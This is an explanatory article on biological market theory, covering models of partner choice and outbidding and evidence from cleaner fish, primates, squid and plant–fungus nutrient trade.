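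In Noë and Hammerstein's many-player model, each chooser has a single commodity of fixed value, such as a place in a nest. Candidates offer something of low or high value, which they produce with either little effort at a low cost or more effort at a high cost. Effort usually determines value, but there is a small probability that low effort produces high value or that high effort produces low value.

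In the version with low sampling costs, each chooser meets a small random group of candidates and compares them at no cost. She can take the best or refuse them all. Everyone without a partner goes on to the next round at a small cost, until one class has no unpaired members left.

Suppose all candidates make little effort. If candidates are scarce, all of them find partners and extra effort would be wasted. If there is a surplus, some are left out, and a rare candidate that makes more effort stands out in its group and is almost certain of a partner. Extra effort is worthwhile once the ratio of candidates to choosers passes a critical value of about (x − c₁)/(x − c₂), where x is the value of what the chooser offers, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of low and high effort. With the snake's numbers, this is (6 − 1)/(6 − 3), or five birds for every three snakes.

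| Birds per snake | Chance that a short-tailed bird finds a nest | Her average payoff | Payoff of a rare long-tailed bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 3 |
| 1.25 | 80% | 4 | 3 |
| 1.67 | 60% | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 33% | 1.7 | 3 |

(This formula corresponds to a market in which only the candidates that find partners bear the cost of effort. If unsuccessful birds also pay for their tails, as in the story, the same reasoning gives a critical ratio of 1.5.)

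Well above the critical ratio, the only stable outcome is for candidates to make a high effort and choosers to accept nothing less. When candidates are scarce, the only stable outcome is low effort. Either outcome can last in a limited range in between, but outside that range supply and demand alone determine the terms.

Because the model has only two levels of effort, it cannot show how far outbidding will go. Noë and Hammerstein describe one natural limit on outbidding. Male bushcrickets give females a nutritious gift at mating, and larger gifts take longer to produce. As gifts grow, fewer males are ready to mate at any one time, so females have fewer to choose from.

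### When comparing offers is expensive

In a model with high sampling costs, a chooser meets only one candidate at a time, and refusing it to look for another has a substantial cost. Such a market has two stable states over a wide range of conditions. In one, choosers insist on high value and candidates make a high effort. In the other, choosers accept anything and candidates make little effort.

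To see how both can be stable, suppose a snake loses 0.5 eggs by searching again. Where most birds have short tails and 1 in 20 has a long one by chance, a snake that refuses a short-tailed bird has a 1 in 20 chance of gaining 2 eggs from her next search. Her average gain is 0.1 eggs, less than the 0.5 she loses by searching, so she should accept the bird. Where most birds have long tails and 1 in 20 has a short one, her average gain is 1.9 eggs, so she should refuse the short-tailed bird. She loses the same number of eggs per search in both populations, but her best choice depends on what the other birds offer.

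The birds' best choice depends in turn on which tails the snakes accept. A long tail brings no advantage if snakes accept any tail, but a bird with a short tail will rarely find a nest if snakes refuse short ones.

Noë and Hammerstein find that the state with poor offers persists even when candidates greatly outnumber choosers. The state with good offers requires at least as many candidates as choosers, and a search cost smaller than the difference between a good offer and a poor one (2 eggs in the example). Two populations with the same numbers of candidates and choosers and the same costs could end up with different terms of exchange because their starting conditions differed.

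Low sampling costs prevent this because the snake sees several tails side by side. Even a snake that would accept any bird chooses the one with the longest tail in the group, so the first long-tailed bird benefits at once. When snakes meet birds one at a time, a preference for long tails has no effect unless the snake will also reject short ones. How choosy she should be is a separate question, since choosiness can evolve along with the offers.

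If finding another partner becomes so difficult that neither side can switch, the two have to deal with each other, and Noë expects partner control to replace partner choice.

### Why some offers must stay poor

The market keeps working because there is a small probability that effort and value do not match. If every bird had a long tail, a snake that accepted the first bird to arrive would do just as well as one that compared several. Indiscriminate snakes could become common by chance, and they would have an advantage if comparing birds took any time or energy. Birds could then save energy by growing shorter tails.

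If 1 bird in 20 has a short tail, a snake that does not compare birds loses 0.1 eggs on average. Selection therefore favours choosers only if they lose less than that by comparing birds. Successful competition among candidates thus tends to remove the differences that make choosing worthwhile. Noë and Hammerstein avoided the problem by assuming that some variation always remains, without explaining where it comes from. An annotated online list of later market models, *A game with one boa constructor and two shadowbirds*, credits Song and Feldman (2013) with a proposed solution, in which non-inherited differences between individuals drive the dynamics.

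### Why the 1994 model leaves out cheating

By cheating, Noë and Hammerstein mean changing the value of a commodity after the pair has formed. A shadowbird cannot do this because she cannot shorten her tail in the middle of the season. As a real example, they cite plants that grow "food bodies" to attract ants. The plant cannot take the food back, and ants that defend it also protect the plant from animals that would eat the leaves. Noë and Hammerstein also set aside cases where something else keeps cheating under control. They wanted to isolate the effect of the market, meaning how far choosers can force candidates to evolve traits that would harm them outside the partnership. (The snake could cheat by eating the bird. Bowles and Hammerstein, retelling the story, assume that the bird is worth more to her as shade than as a meal.)

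Noë and Hammerstein thought that cooperation in which cheating matters little was more common than cooperation in which it is a major problem. But they conceded that cheating might have destroyed most of the partnerships it could affect. If so, their model may describe the markets that survived without explaining why others never formed. The model also fits poorly when a partner delivers a service gradually and can lower its quality at any moment.

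*Mutualism, market effects and partner control* (Johnstone and Bshary, 2008) adds cheating to a market model. The model is based on cleaner fish, which eat parasites off the skin of other fish, called clients, but also gain by biting off healthy tissue. Most clients cannot retaliate, but they can leave. In the model, the cleaner controls how much it bites and the client controls how long it stays. The time each then needs to find a new partner depends on the relative numbers of cleaners and clients.

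Whether biting earns a cleaner more than honesty depends on how long it takes to find another client. In a made-up case, an honest cleaner earns 1 point a minute and keeps each client for four minutes, while a biting cleaner earns 2 points a minute but loses each client after one. If the next client is already waiting, biting earns twice as much per minute. If finding another client takes four minutes, the honest cleaner earns 4 points every eight minutes, or 0.5 a minute, and the biting cleaner earns 2 points every five minutes, or 0.4 a minute.

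Johnstone and Bshary could not solve their equations exactly, so they computed results for representative values. In these results, cleaners bit less as clients became scarcer, and stopped altogether if the rewards of biting were small enough. Clients also became less tolerant of a given amount of biting because they could replace their cleaners more easily, but visits lasted longer because cleaners were biting less. Cleaners bit more when they could make it harder for clients to escape.

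In this model, supply and demand affect both how much a partner offers before an exchange and how honestly it behaves once the exchange has begun. But the market works through partner control, because the client does not compare cleaners before a visit.

### Markets without contracts

Economists' textbook model of a market, called Walrasian after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras, assumes that contracts cover every aspect of an exchange that matters to the traders and cost nothing to enforce. The price then moves until the quantity supplied equals the quantity demanded, which economists call market clearing.

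Bowles, an economist, and Hammerstein give three reasons why this model suits biology poorly. First, it assumes traders with extraordinary powers of reasoning, whereas other organisms at most behave as if they were maximising fitness, because natural selection has shaped them to. Second, it does not explain who meets whom, what traders know or how they settle on terms. In Noë and Hammerstein's model, the order of meetings and the effort of comparing offers largely determine the result. Third, other animals do not have contracts that a third party will enforce.

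Without contracts, even a large surplus may do little to improve an offer. Male fruit flies can supply far more sperm than females need, yet females generally get only sperm, without food or parental care. Males also add a toxic protein to their seminal fluid that shortens the female's life. Hammerstein and Noë note that females could force males to be less toxic only if they could test for the toxin before mating. A male could likewise promise parental care and then desert. Unemployed workers who offer to work harder for the same wage face a similar problem, because the employer cannot enforce the promise. A surplus of candidates improves an offer only when choosers can check what they are getting or withhold something from those who fail to deliver. A long tail meets this condition because the snake can see it and the bird cannot take it back.

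Biological markets are also unlikely to clear, because the number of traders seldom depends on the exchange alone. A drought may kill one species of plant without killing its pollinators. Hammerstein and Noë expect the pollinators to switch to another plant instead of starving.

Some biological models produce something close to a market price. Wyatt and colleagues (2014) modelled plants that trade carbon for phosphorus with the fungi on their roots, where each plant and each fungus has several partners. In the stable outcome, each trader divides what it gives among its partners in proportion to what it receives from them. If a plant has 100 units of carbon to give and receives 30 units of phosphorus from one fungus and 10 from another, it gives them 75 and 25. Both fungi get 2.5 units of carbon for each unit of phosphorus. In the model, every trader in a class (plants or fungi) ends up with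 the same rate, and trade lasts only if each individual has enough competitors in its own class. In 2016 Hammerstein and Noë wrote that nobody yet knew whether real plants and fungi follow this proportional rule.

Loch-Temzelides (2021) goes further, arguing from experimental results on underground nutrient trade that biological markets are Walrasian after all. The disagreement may be narrower than it sounds, because Wyatt and colleagues obtained a uniform exchange rate without assuming any contracts. A rate that matches the textbook outcome is therefore not evidence that the textbook assumptions hold.

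Noë argues that biologists should be able to use biological market theory to predict which way an exchange rate will move when supply or demand changes, but probably not the rate itself. Economists also struggle to predict exact prices, even though they can express the value of every commodity in money.

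## Evidence for markets among animals, plants and microbes

Biological market theory predicts that exchange rates will change with supply and demand, and that potential partners will offer more when rivals are present. Researchers can test both predictions by changing the number of traders, or by comparing places and seasons where the numbers already differ. Showing that both organisms benefit from an exchange is not enough, because every theory of mutualism predicts that.

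Lycaenid butterfly caterpillars, which feed the ants that guard them, are a simple example of a biological market. In the 1990s, Leimar and Axén found that the caterpillars give off more attractive scents and offer more sugary food when ants are scarce.

Evidence can also come from traits that choice has shaped over generations. In the lazuli bunting, a North American songbird, yearling males have dull, immature plumage. Dominant males let these yearlings settle next to them and then father some of the chicks of the yearlings' mates, while the yearlings gain a territory and a few chicks. A yearling can't grow bright feathers in mid-season, so he can't become a stronger rival once he has settled. Noë and Hammerstein had proposed the same explanation for purple martins, but martins now breed mostly in artificial nest boxes, which are too recent for the plumage to have evolved in response. The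 buntings are a better case because they live in a natural setting. They support the idea that choice can select for a trait, but they don't provide an exchange rate whose changes could be observed.

How well an animal treats its partners can vary without reflecting a market price. The animal may treat one partner better than another because that partner offers more food, outranks it or could kill it.

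### Cleaner fish and clients that can go elsewhere

The best-studied cleaner fish is the wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus*. Each cleaner keeps to a station of a few cubic metres, and clients typically visit it 5 to 30 times a day. Some client species, called residents, have small territories with only one station in reach, while others, called visitors, range over several stations. Researchers can use this difference in outside options to test partner choice without moving any fish.

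When a resident and a visitor arrive together, a cleaner should serve the visitor first, because the visitor may go to a competitor while the resident has to wait or come back later. Redouan Bshary watched this happen on reefs in the Egyptian Red Sea, and he and Noë reviewed the results in a 2003 chapter also titled *Biological markets*. Cleaners served the visitor first in 65 of 66 cases. They broke off with a resident to serve a visitor 51 times, and did the reverse once.

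The cleaners' preference for visitors did not depend on size, even though larger fish carry more parasites and so offer a bigger meal. The visitor was the smaller fish in 33 of these 118 cases. Cleaners also risked losing visitors they ignored. Bshary and Schäffer (2002) followed 13 long-nosed parrotfish, a visitor species, for up to two hours each. The median rate of return to the same station for the next inspection was 60% after an inspection, but 0% after the cleaner had ignored the fish in favour of another client.

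Visitors could still be better food for reasons other than size, such as picking up more parasites as they travel. Bshary and the biologist Alexandra Grutter ruled this out by replacing the clients with two plastic plates that held equal amounts of mashed shrimp. A cleaner that ate from the "visitor" plate first could then eat from the "resident" plate too, but if it started with the resident plate, they pulled the visitor plate away. Within 20 trials, the median cleaner started with the visitor plate 80% of the time. Since the food was the same, only the risk of losing it could explain the preference.

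Bshary and Noë (2023), in *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics*, report that all six adult cleaners in a later comparison solved this task, while juvenile cleaners and most of the chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys failed to solve it within 100 trials. Adult cleaners from reefs with many fish did better than those from reefs with few. Visitors can switch stations more easily on a crowded reef, so cleaners there have more opportunity to learn that they lose visitors by responding slowly.

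### Why predators get the best service

Cleaner fish prefer a client's protective skin mucus to its parasites. Clients jolt when a cleaner bites off mucus, so researchers count jolts to measure how well a cleaner behaves. Market theory predicts that cleaners will bite visitors less than residents.

Visitors do switch stations when they are treated badly. The parrotfish returned to the same station after 65% of inspections that ended without a conflict, but went to a different one about 90% of the time after a bite. On average, harmless visitor species also jolted less than harmless resident species, but the difference was not significant when Bshary compared species of similar size.

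Resident clients instead chased the cleaner after more than 60% of bites, which nearly always ended the inspection. When the same client returned a few minutes later, the cleaner usually did not bite it. The median was 0 jolts (the sign of a bite) per 100 seconds, compared with an average of about 5.

Cleaners treat predatory clients best. Predators make up about 15% of client species, and they also had a median of 0 jolts per 100 seconds, whether they could reach one station or several. A bite takes only a little mucus from a predator, but it may provoke the predator to kill the cleaner.

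| Client | Stations within reach | Usual response to a bite | How often cleaners bite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless resident | One | Chases the cleaner | About as often as a visitor of similar size |
| Harmless visitor | Several | Goes to another station next time | About as often as a resident of similar size |
| Predator | One or several | Could eat the cleaner | Almost never |

Partner control can therefore override partner choice. But the comparison between residents and visitors does not rule out an effect of choice on biting, because each group has a remedy and the two may work equally well. A better test of what choice contributes would use clients with no remedy. Bshary and Grutter gave cleaners anaesthetised surgeonfish without parasites, along with prawns as an alternative food, and most cleaners scraped the surgeonfish instead of eating the prawns. In the wild, a species of pufferfish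 that swims too poorly to get away jolted at almost every touch from an adult cleaner. Fish that can neither leave nor retaliate fare badly, so the ability to leave probably protects visitors.

Some species also visit cleaners both alone and in large schools, which allows a comparison within a species. Lone fish jolted about 5 times per 100 seconds and fish in schools about 20 times. Bshary and Noë suggest that a fish in a school cannot leave until the others do, so the cleaner has little to lose by biting it. But a school also brings many customers at once, which would worsen the service in a market anyway. The data, unpublished at the time, cannot separate these effects.

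Bshary also moved cleaners 200–400 metres along the coast, to places where clients were unlikely to know them. Resident clients fled from the newcomers in a median of 16% of interactions and chased them without provocation in 26%. The newcomers did not bite, and in about 80% of encounters they stroked the client with their fins throughout, which prevents a cleaner from feeding. Visiting clients and newcomers behaved normally towards each other from the start. So even where the market doesn't determine the number of bites, it determines which clients have to make an effort to stop a cleaner from cheating.

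Thomas Adam reported in *Competition encourages cooperation* (2010) that clients received better service when cleaner fish competed for them. Roche and colleagues found that choice of stations, agility, body size, parasite load and mucus quality were about equally important in explaining how often clients jolt. Clients with more parasites jolted less, as market theory predicts for valuable customers, but clients with better mucus jolted more, even though many of them could go elsewhere.

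### What happened when cleaners became scarce

Comparisons between species leave many differences uncontrolled, so the better test is to change the number of traders. Triki, Li Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Marine Cleaning Mutualism Defies Standard Logic of Supply and Demand*, removed almost half the cleaners from a reef. They expected the remaining cleaners to favour visitors even more, bite more and stroke less. The cleaners did favour visitors more, but their biting and stroking did not change.

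Removing cleaners still harmed the clients, although it did not worsen the terms of trade. The remaining cleaners did not work longer hours, so clients had fewer inspections, and blood tests suggested that the clients became more anaemic, probably because of parasites.

One explanation is that a well-fed cleaner has less reason to bite. Suppose a bite of mucus is worth 3 points more than a parasite to a hungry cleaner but only 1 point more to a full one, and that biting loses a cleaner 2 points on average through chases and lost clients. Then only the hungry cleaner gains by biting. When cleaners are scarce, each can feed more easily, which makes biting less attractive. But clients with more parasites also tolerate more biting, which lowers the risk. If the expected loss fell to 0.5 points, the full cleaner would gain by biting too. The two effects may have cancelled out on the reef.

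Triki, Li Richter and colleagues (2025) tested the hunger part of this explanation in *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging*. They reanalysed field records of 16 cleaners and ran three laboratory experiments with live clients, in which cleaners had either eaten five minutes earlier or not since the previous afternoon. In the field records and all three experiments, well-fed cleaners made clients jolt less. In four further experiments, they offered cleaners flakes in place of parasites and prawn in place of mucus, and removed the plate as soon as the cleaner ate prawn. Well-fed cleaners ate more flakes only when the prawn was not much more tempting than the flakes. These results make the explanation plausible for the reef, but it also requires that the clients there carried more parasites and that the remaining cleaners ate more,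 and nobody had measured either directly.

Bshary regards a cleaner fish's bite as cheating, which clients need some form of partner control to prevent, while Noë regards it as closer to haggling, in which the cleaner tries to get the best price within the range the market allows. Bshary doubts that a client that swims off is negotiating, and thinks the bad experience has changed its preferences. This disagreement affects how much the removal experiment counts against market theory. If bites are part of the price, the price failed to rise when cleaners became scarce. If they are cheating, the original version of the theory made no prediction about them, because it set cheating aside.

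### Vervet monkeys that provide food

In *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers*, Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues (2009) varied the supply of food providers in two groups of wild vervet monkeys in South Africa's Loskop Dam Nature Reserve. They first trained one low-ranking female in each group to open a food container for everyone, then measured grooming that involved her during the following hour. Later they gave a second low-ranking female in each group a container of her own.

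Grooming removes dirt and parasites and builds bonds, but it takes time the groomer could spend feeding or watching for predators. Low-ranking females normally groom others much more than others groom them. *Monkeynomics* (Yong 2009) reports that researchers measured this imbalance during seven months of observation before the experiment. During the experiment, all four providers received more grooming relative to what they gave. When the second provider appeared, the first lost part of her gain, and in Yong's account the two ended up at a similar, intermediate level.

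The others groomed the first female less even though she had not become less cooperative and her rank and relatives had not changed. Something about the arrival of a rival supplier had lowered her value, which makes the experiment unusually good evidence for a market.

The experiment does not rule out one simpler explanation. Yong reports that the researchers divided the original amount of food, five pieces of apple, between the two containers. Each provider then supplied about half as much as the first had on her own. A monkey that grooms others in proportion to the food it associates with them would also groom the first provider less, without ever comparing her with the second. Putting five pieces in each container could separate the explanations. A monkey that goes by association alone should then groom the first provider as much as before, but competition should still reduce the grooming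 she receives.

The researchers also had to give a low-ranking animal control over something that stronger ones wanted. *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads* reports that the trained females refused to open the container while any higher-ranking monkey was close. The dominant monkeys learned, one by one, to stay about 10 metres away. Nobody could therefore force a provider to open it, which meets one of Noë and Hammerstein's restrictions. But once it was open, dominant monkeys could eat most of the food, and a provider had no obvious way to exclude those who hadn't groomed her.

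Animals may not give anything in return for benefits they can get free. O'Hearn, Beckmann and colleagues (2025), in *Increased female competition for males with enhanced foraging skills in Guinea baboons*, gave one male in each of three groups, one in a zoo and two in the wild, a box of peanuts that only he could open. Guinea baboons live in parties made up of several units, each with one breeding male and his females. Females in the provider's own unit groomed him 10 times as much as before and were four times as aggressive near him. The more a female ate from the box, the stronger her response. Grooming and aggression returned to normal within two weeks of the box's removal. Males from other units ate plenty of the peanuts but didn't change their behaviour towards him.

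O'Hearn and colleagues conclude that the females were responding to the food he supplied and had not come to regard him as skilled. This is roughly what market theory requires, but the theory does not by itself explain why only one class of eaters gave him anything in return. Each group had only one provider, so the experiment also could not show how a competitor would affect what he received.

### Grooming as a price

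Louise Barrett and Peter Henzi were the first to study grooming systematically as a market. Researchers can time grooming to the second, and primates groom others in exchange for being groomed, support in fights, tolerance near food, mating and access to infants. Grooming therefore has some of the uses of money, although an animal can't save it or pass it on.

Female baboons like to handle other females' infants, but they must groom the mother first. Henzi and Barrett predicted that they would have to groom for longer when the group had fewer infants, and found this both when the mother outranked the visitor and when she did not. The size of the effect differed between the two cases, so rank also influenced how long visitors had to groom. According to *Biological Market examples*, researchers have since found similar "baby markets" in sooty mangabeys, vervets, long-tailed macaques, spider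 monkeys and golden snub-nosed monkeys, but should not expect to find them in every species.

Noe, Fruteau and van Damme (2010), in *Infant access and handling in sooty mangabeys and vervet monkeys*, found that mothers received less grooming when many infants were present, and less as their infants grew older. The age effect fits market theory if older infants are less attractive. Vervet females also handled infants for longer when there were fewer of them, but only if they were frequent grooming partners of the mother. An existing relationship with the mother therefore gave females better access to infants than a single bout of grooming did.

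Mating markets show similar changes. Male long-tailed macaques groom females for longer before mating when more males are nearby, which looks like outbidding. *Mating First, Mating More* reports a seasonal change in sifakas, a kind of lemur. Before the mating period, the grooming males gave females matched the grooming they received. During the mating period, the grooming they gave matched how often they mated.

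Nearly all of this evidence is observational. Seasons with few infants may also differ from seasons with many in food, temperature or the number of tense relationships in the group, and any of these could change how long females groom. The pattern recurs in enough species, and often enough in the predicted direction, that some kind of market effect is the most likely explanation, but its size is much less certain. Primates also live in stable groups with ranks and long memories, so how long one grooms another today may depend on how they treated each other last year.

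### Partners without brains

Market theory does not require traders to think. The Hawaiian bobtail squid keeps glowing bacteria in an organ on its underside, and their light hides its silhouette from predators below. Young squid recruit these bacteria from seawater, where other species vastly outnumber them. Hammerstein and Noë describe how the squid's antibacterial defences keep most other species out. Every day the squid also expels 90–95% of the bacteria in the organ, and it somehow eliminates those that do not glow. This favours bacteria that produce light. The squid selects among its partners, much as legumes appear to do when they cut off unproductive nodules, but nobody has shown that it demands more light when bacteria are plentiful.

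Plants give the fungi on their roots carbon, as sugars and fats, in return for minerals such as phosphorus. This trade comes closer to a market with a measurable exchange rate. In 2011 Toby Kiers, who had led the soybean experiment on sanctions, published *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis* with colleagues. They grew *Medicago* plants with three fungal species that differed in how generous they were with phosphorus. They then gave the plants labelled carbon dioxide and found that more of the carbon went to the more generous species.

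The same team also grew pieces of root in divided dishes. When the fungus had more phosphorus on one side of a dish, the roots sent more carbon to that side. When the researchers instead gave some roots more sugar than others, the fungus sent more phosphorus to the roots with more sugar. Kiers and colleagues concluded that each partner has control over the other, so neither can enslave the other.

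But the divided-dish results may have a purely physiological explanation. A thread of fungus with plenty of phosphorus can grow faster and so draw in more carbon, even if the plant doesn't discriminate between partners. Roots with plenty of sugar may likewise take up more phosphorus because they can use more. Florian Walder and Marcel van der Heijden argued in 2015 that reciprocal rewards apply to only some plant–fungus partnerships, and that much of the exchange depends on factors such as how strongly each partner draws on a resource.

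In 2012, Walder and colleagues grew flax and sorghum together on one fungal network. The sorghum supplied most of the carbon, but the flax received up to 94% of the nitrogen and phosphorus that the network delivered. The flax grew much better as a result, while the sorghum's growth barely changed. This result is hard to reconcile with the model of Wyatt and colleagues, in which every plant in a market ends up trading at the same rate. It is weaker evidence against the general idea of a market, since the sorghum may have given up little by supplying the carbon.

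Kiers and colleagues replied to critics in 2016 with *Misconceptions on the application of biological market theory to the mycorrhizal symbiosis*. In 2019 a group that included Kiers and Noë reported that a fungus moved phosphorus from rich patches to poor ones, where roots presumably needed it more. This is consistent with the fungus trading where demand is highest. Bshary and Noë add that fungi can store nitrogen out of the plant's reach, which would let them influence the terms of trade.

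More recent work has favoured the sceptics. In 2024 Bunn and colleagues reviewed studies that had tested whether plants send more carbon to fungi that deliver more nutrients, and concluded that the evidence did not show that plants directly regulate carbon in this way. They thought it fitted better with a "surplus carbon" hypothesis, in which plants release carbon they cannot use for growth. A plant short of nitrogen or phosphorus can still make sugar but cannot build much tissue with it, so it loses little by passing the excess to a fungus. The 2025 model of plants and fungi described earlier also supports the sceptics, because it does not involve any choice among partners.

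The argon treatment in the soybean experiment avoided much of this difficulty. A comparable test for fungi would have to stop a fungus from delivering phosphorus without changing how much carbon it can take up for growth. If the plant then cut its carbon supply to that fungus but not to its neighbours, surplus carbon would be a poor explanation for the difference.

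## When it pays to be choosy

Partner choice can undermine itself because it tends to remove the poor partners that make choosing worthwhile. Noë and Hammerstein assumed that some poor offers always remain. Later researchers let cooperation evolve together with choosiness, the lowest level of cooperation a chooser will accept before looking for someone else, so each can change the conditions under which the other evolves.

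### Cooperation and choosiness evolving together

John McNamara and colleagues published a model of this kind in *Nature* in 2008, which the University of Bristol's *Why it pays to be choosy* describes. Every individual in a large population has two traits. Its cooperativeness is the effort it puts into producing benefits for its partner, and its choosiness is the minimum cooperativeness it will accept in return. Neither trait changes during its life or responds to the partner's behaviour, so individuals can leave a partner but cannot retaliate or negotiate.

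In each time step, pairs play a game in which an individual does best by letting its partner do the work. As Yam explains in *Choosiness for Cooperation*, either player can then end the partnership, in which case both get random new partners for the next round. Changing partners lowers an individual's payoff, so those whose partners keep leaving them do worse than those in lasting pairs.

Leaving a partner is worthwhile only if there are better partners to find and enough time left to benefit from one. Suppose the present partner provides 2 points a round, another would provide 3, and finding that one takes four rounds. Searching means giving up the 8 points the present partner would have provided in those rounds.

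| Rounds left | Points from staying | Points from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 12 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 40 | 48 |

If the search took one round instead of four, leaving would be better with as few as four rounds left. Long-lived animals such as humans therefore have more reason to be choosy.

Once some individuals are choosy, an uncooperative individual loses its partners and has to search for new ones. This raises the average level of cooperation, which in turn makes it worthwhile to demand more. Choosiness and cooperation therefore increase together, even from an uncooperative start. Each step depends on variation in how much individuals cooperate. If everyone gave exactly 2 points, an individual that insisted on 2.5 would never find a partner, and one that insisted on 2 would do no better than one that accepted anything.

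Two features of the model limit how choosy individuals become, as Akcay (2018) notes in *A nice twist on partner choice theory*. Individuals can die at any time, so one that rejects a mediocre partner may die before it finds another. And cooperators are rarer among individuals looking for partners than in the population as a whole, because they tend to be in lasting pairs already. Suppose 80 of 100 individuals are cooperators, and 70 of those cooperators are paired with each other. The 30 individuals still looking are 10 cooperators and 20 defectors, so an individual that leaves its partner has about a one in three chance of meeting a cooperator, even though four in five of the population are cooperators.

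### Why choice needs a supply of cheats

*Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms* (Foster and Kokko, 2006) studies the same problem in a mutualism between a host, such as a plant, and the many unrelated strains of symbiont living on it. In the model, hosts differ in how much they give and how strongly they choose, while symbionts differ only in how much they give. A choosy host directs more of its help to the more cooperative symbionts. Choosing uses some of the host's energy and may reduce the total number of symbionts.

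Some arithmetic with their equations shows how the benefit of choice disappears. Take a host that gives as much as it can and chooses at strength 1, on a scale from 0 to 3. With the values Foster and Kokko used in their main simulations, choosing at this strength lowers the host's fitness by 0.1 units. What it gains depends on how many symbionts are cheats. (The figures assume that every symbiont either cooperates fully or gives nothing, and they leave out any harm that choice does to symbiont numbers.)

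| Share of cooperative symbionts before choice | Share after choice | Host's gain from choosing | Host's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 96% | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 99.96% | 0.016 | 0.1 |

In the last row, a host that takes any symbiont does better than a choosy one. Choosy hosts become rarer, so symbionts that give nothing are no longer at a disadvantage. In the simulations, choice disappeared first, then the symbionts' cooperation, then the hosts'.

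Foster and Kokko could prevent the collapse by adding less cooperative symbionts in every generation. They did this with immigrants from a population that had not changed since the start of the simulation:

| Immigrants as a share of symbionts, each generation | Result over 2,000 generations |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | Cooperation evolves, then collapses |
| 0.01% | Cooperation and choice rise and fall in cycles |
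| 1% | Cooperation and choice persist |

Mutation can also sustain cooperation, which persisted when a tenth of the symbionts became slightly less cooperative in each generation. Adding variety among the hosts stabilised the mutualism only if very choosy hosts kept arriving, and Foster and Kokko could not think of a plausible source for them.

Cooperation can collapse even when choosing lowers hosts' fitness only slightly. In the simulation where this happened, choosing never lowered the hosts' average fitness by more than 5%, and the reduction was under 2% by the time the symbionts stopped cooperating. Nobody had measured this reduction in real hosts, so it is hard to say how many mutualisms are at risk.

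The evidence from nature that cheats keep partner choice worthwhile is suggestive at best. Foster and Kokko list mutualisms in which uncooperative partners persist, such as honey mesquite plants without nectar, algae that invest little in the jellyfish they live in, and rhizobia that fix no nitrogen. They also cite fungus-growing ants, which must tend their gardens carefully or lose them to a specialist parasite, so the parasite keeps careful tending worthwhile. But cheats would also persist if choice were unreliable, and their presence doesn't show that choice would vanish without them. Removing the cheats and following the hosts for many generations would test this. For legumes, at least, a steady supply of cheats is easy to explain because mutation readily produces them.

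Research on mating has a similar puzzle, called the lek paradox. If all females prefer the males with the best genes, the genetic differences between males should shrink until the preference is useless. Foster and Kokko suspect that partner choice in cooperation is easier to explain, because the chooser can gain even when partners don't differ genetically. A plant that chooses a fungus for its phosphorus, for example, gains from any difference in supply, even if one fungus supplies more only because it grew in richer soil.

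### Walking away

The simplest form of choosiness requires no comparison between partners. In Athena Aktipis's simulations, players using a strategy called Walk Away always cooperated and left any partner that defected. The strategy beat tit-for-tat and every other strategy she included. *Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) describes it as a social version of a common foraging rule: stay where conditions are good and otherwise move on. The player only needs to notice when a partner has cheated it, and does not have to recognise defectors in advance.

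Earlier models had suggested that movement helps defectors, as it did the Rover strategy, and the biologists Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar had concluded that mobility limits cooperation. Aktipis notes that her results resemble theirs in that defectors beat cooperators only when finding a new partner was easy.

A defector that, like Rover, can find a new victim at once earns 3 points a round, while two Walk Away players who stay together earn 2 each. If finding another victim takes one round, the defector earns 3 points every two rounds, or 1.5 a round, which is less than the Walk Away players earn. A cooperator can stop searching once it meets another cooperator, but a defector has to search again after each partner it cheats.

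Other simulations point the same way:

- Campenni and Schino (2014), in *Partner choice promotes cooperation*, gave their agents a rule of always cooperating and choosing partners by the benefits received from them. These agents outperformed selfish ones that did not cooperate.
- Wu, Fu and Wang (2011), in *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, placed players on a grid and let those whom defectors had exploited move to a nearby site. Cooperation lasted under a wide range of conditions, and did better when individuals played more rounds between episodes of selection.

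Wu and colleagues' result on the number of rounds matches McNamara's condition that an individual must have time to benefit from a new partner.

### Why cooperation does not rise without limit

If choosers always prefer more generous partners, each candidate gains by being a little more generous than its rivals. In *Why cooperation is not running away*, Geoffroy, Baumard and André (2019) asked where this process, which they call runaway cooperation, stops. In their model, each increase in help is harder on the helper than the last, so there is a best level of help, beyond which a pair loses by doing more.

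Suppose the benefit an individual receives equals its partner's level of cooperation, and its own cost is a quarter of the square of its own level. (Geoffroy and colleagues used a payoff of this form, but these numbers are for illustration.)

| Level of cooperation, both partners | Benefit to each | Cost to each | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
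| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Everyone does best when all cooperate at level 2. But suppose choosers start to insist on more, so that an individual at level 2 spends a third of its time alone and earns an average of 0.67 a round. A rival at level 2.2 that always has a partner at level 2 earns 0.79. The rival's level spreads, choosers can insist on more again, and cooperation keeps rising. At level 4, the gain from cooperating is gone. In the model of Geoffroy and colleagues, individuals at evolutionary equilibrium could end up with the same payoff as if they had never cooperated.

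Geoffroy and colleagues' solution is to let choosiness depend on an individual's own level of cooperation. Individuals that give little accept partners who give little, and those that give a lot hold out for partners who do the same, so individuals end up with partners like themselves. If the matching is perfect, each member of a pair gets a payoff of 1 at level 2 but only 0.75 at level 3, so level 2 spreads. In their model, cooperation approaches the level with the highest payoff as the cost of changing partners approaches zero.

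It is less certain that cooperation would run away without this flexibility. Akcay, who handled the peer review, objected that early drafts overstated the danger. The danger arises when partnerships last long and unpaired individuals quickly meet new candidates. The early drafts also ignored mortality and the poor quality of the individuals still looking for partners, both of which discourage choosers from holding out. Even in the original results, cooperation cancelled its own benefits only when individuals varied a lot in cooperativeness. With intermediate variation, it came close to the best level without any flexibility. Choosers have no reason to choose when individuals vary too little, but they may demand more than is good for anyone when individuals vary a lot.

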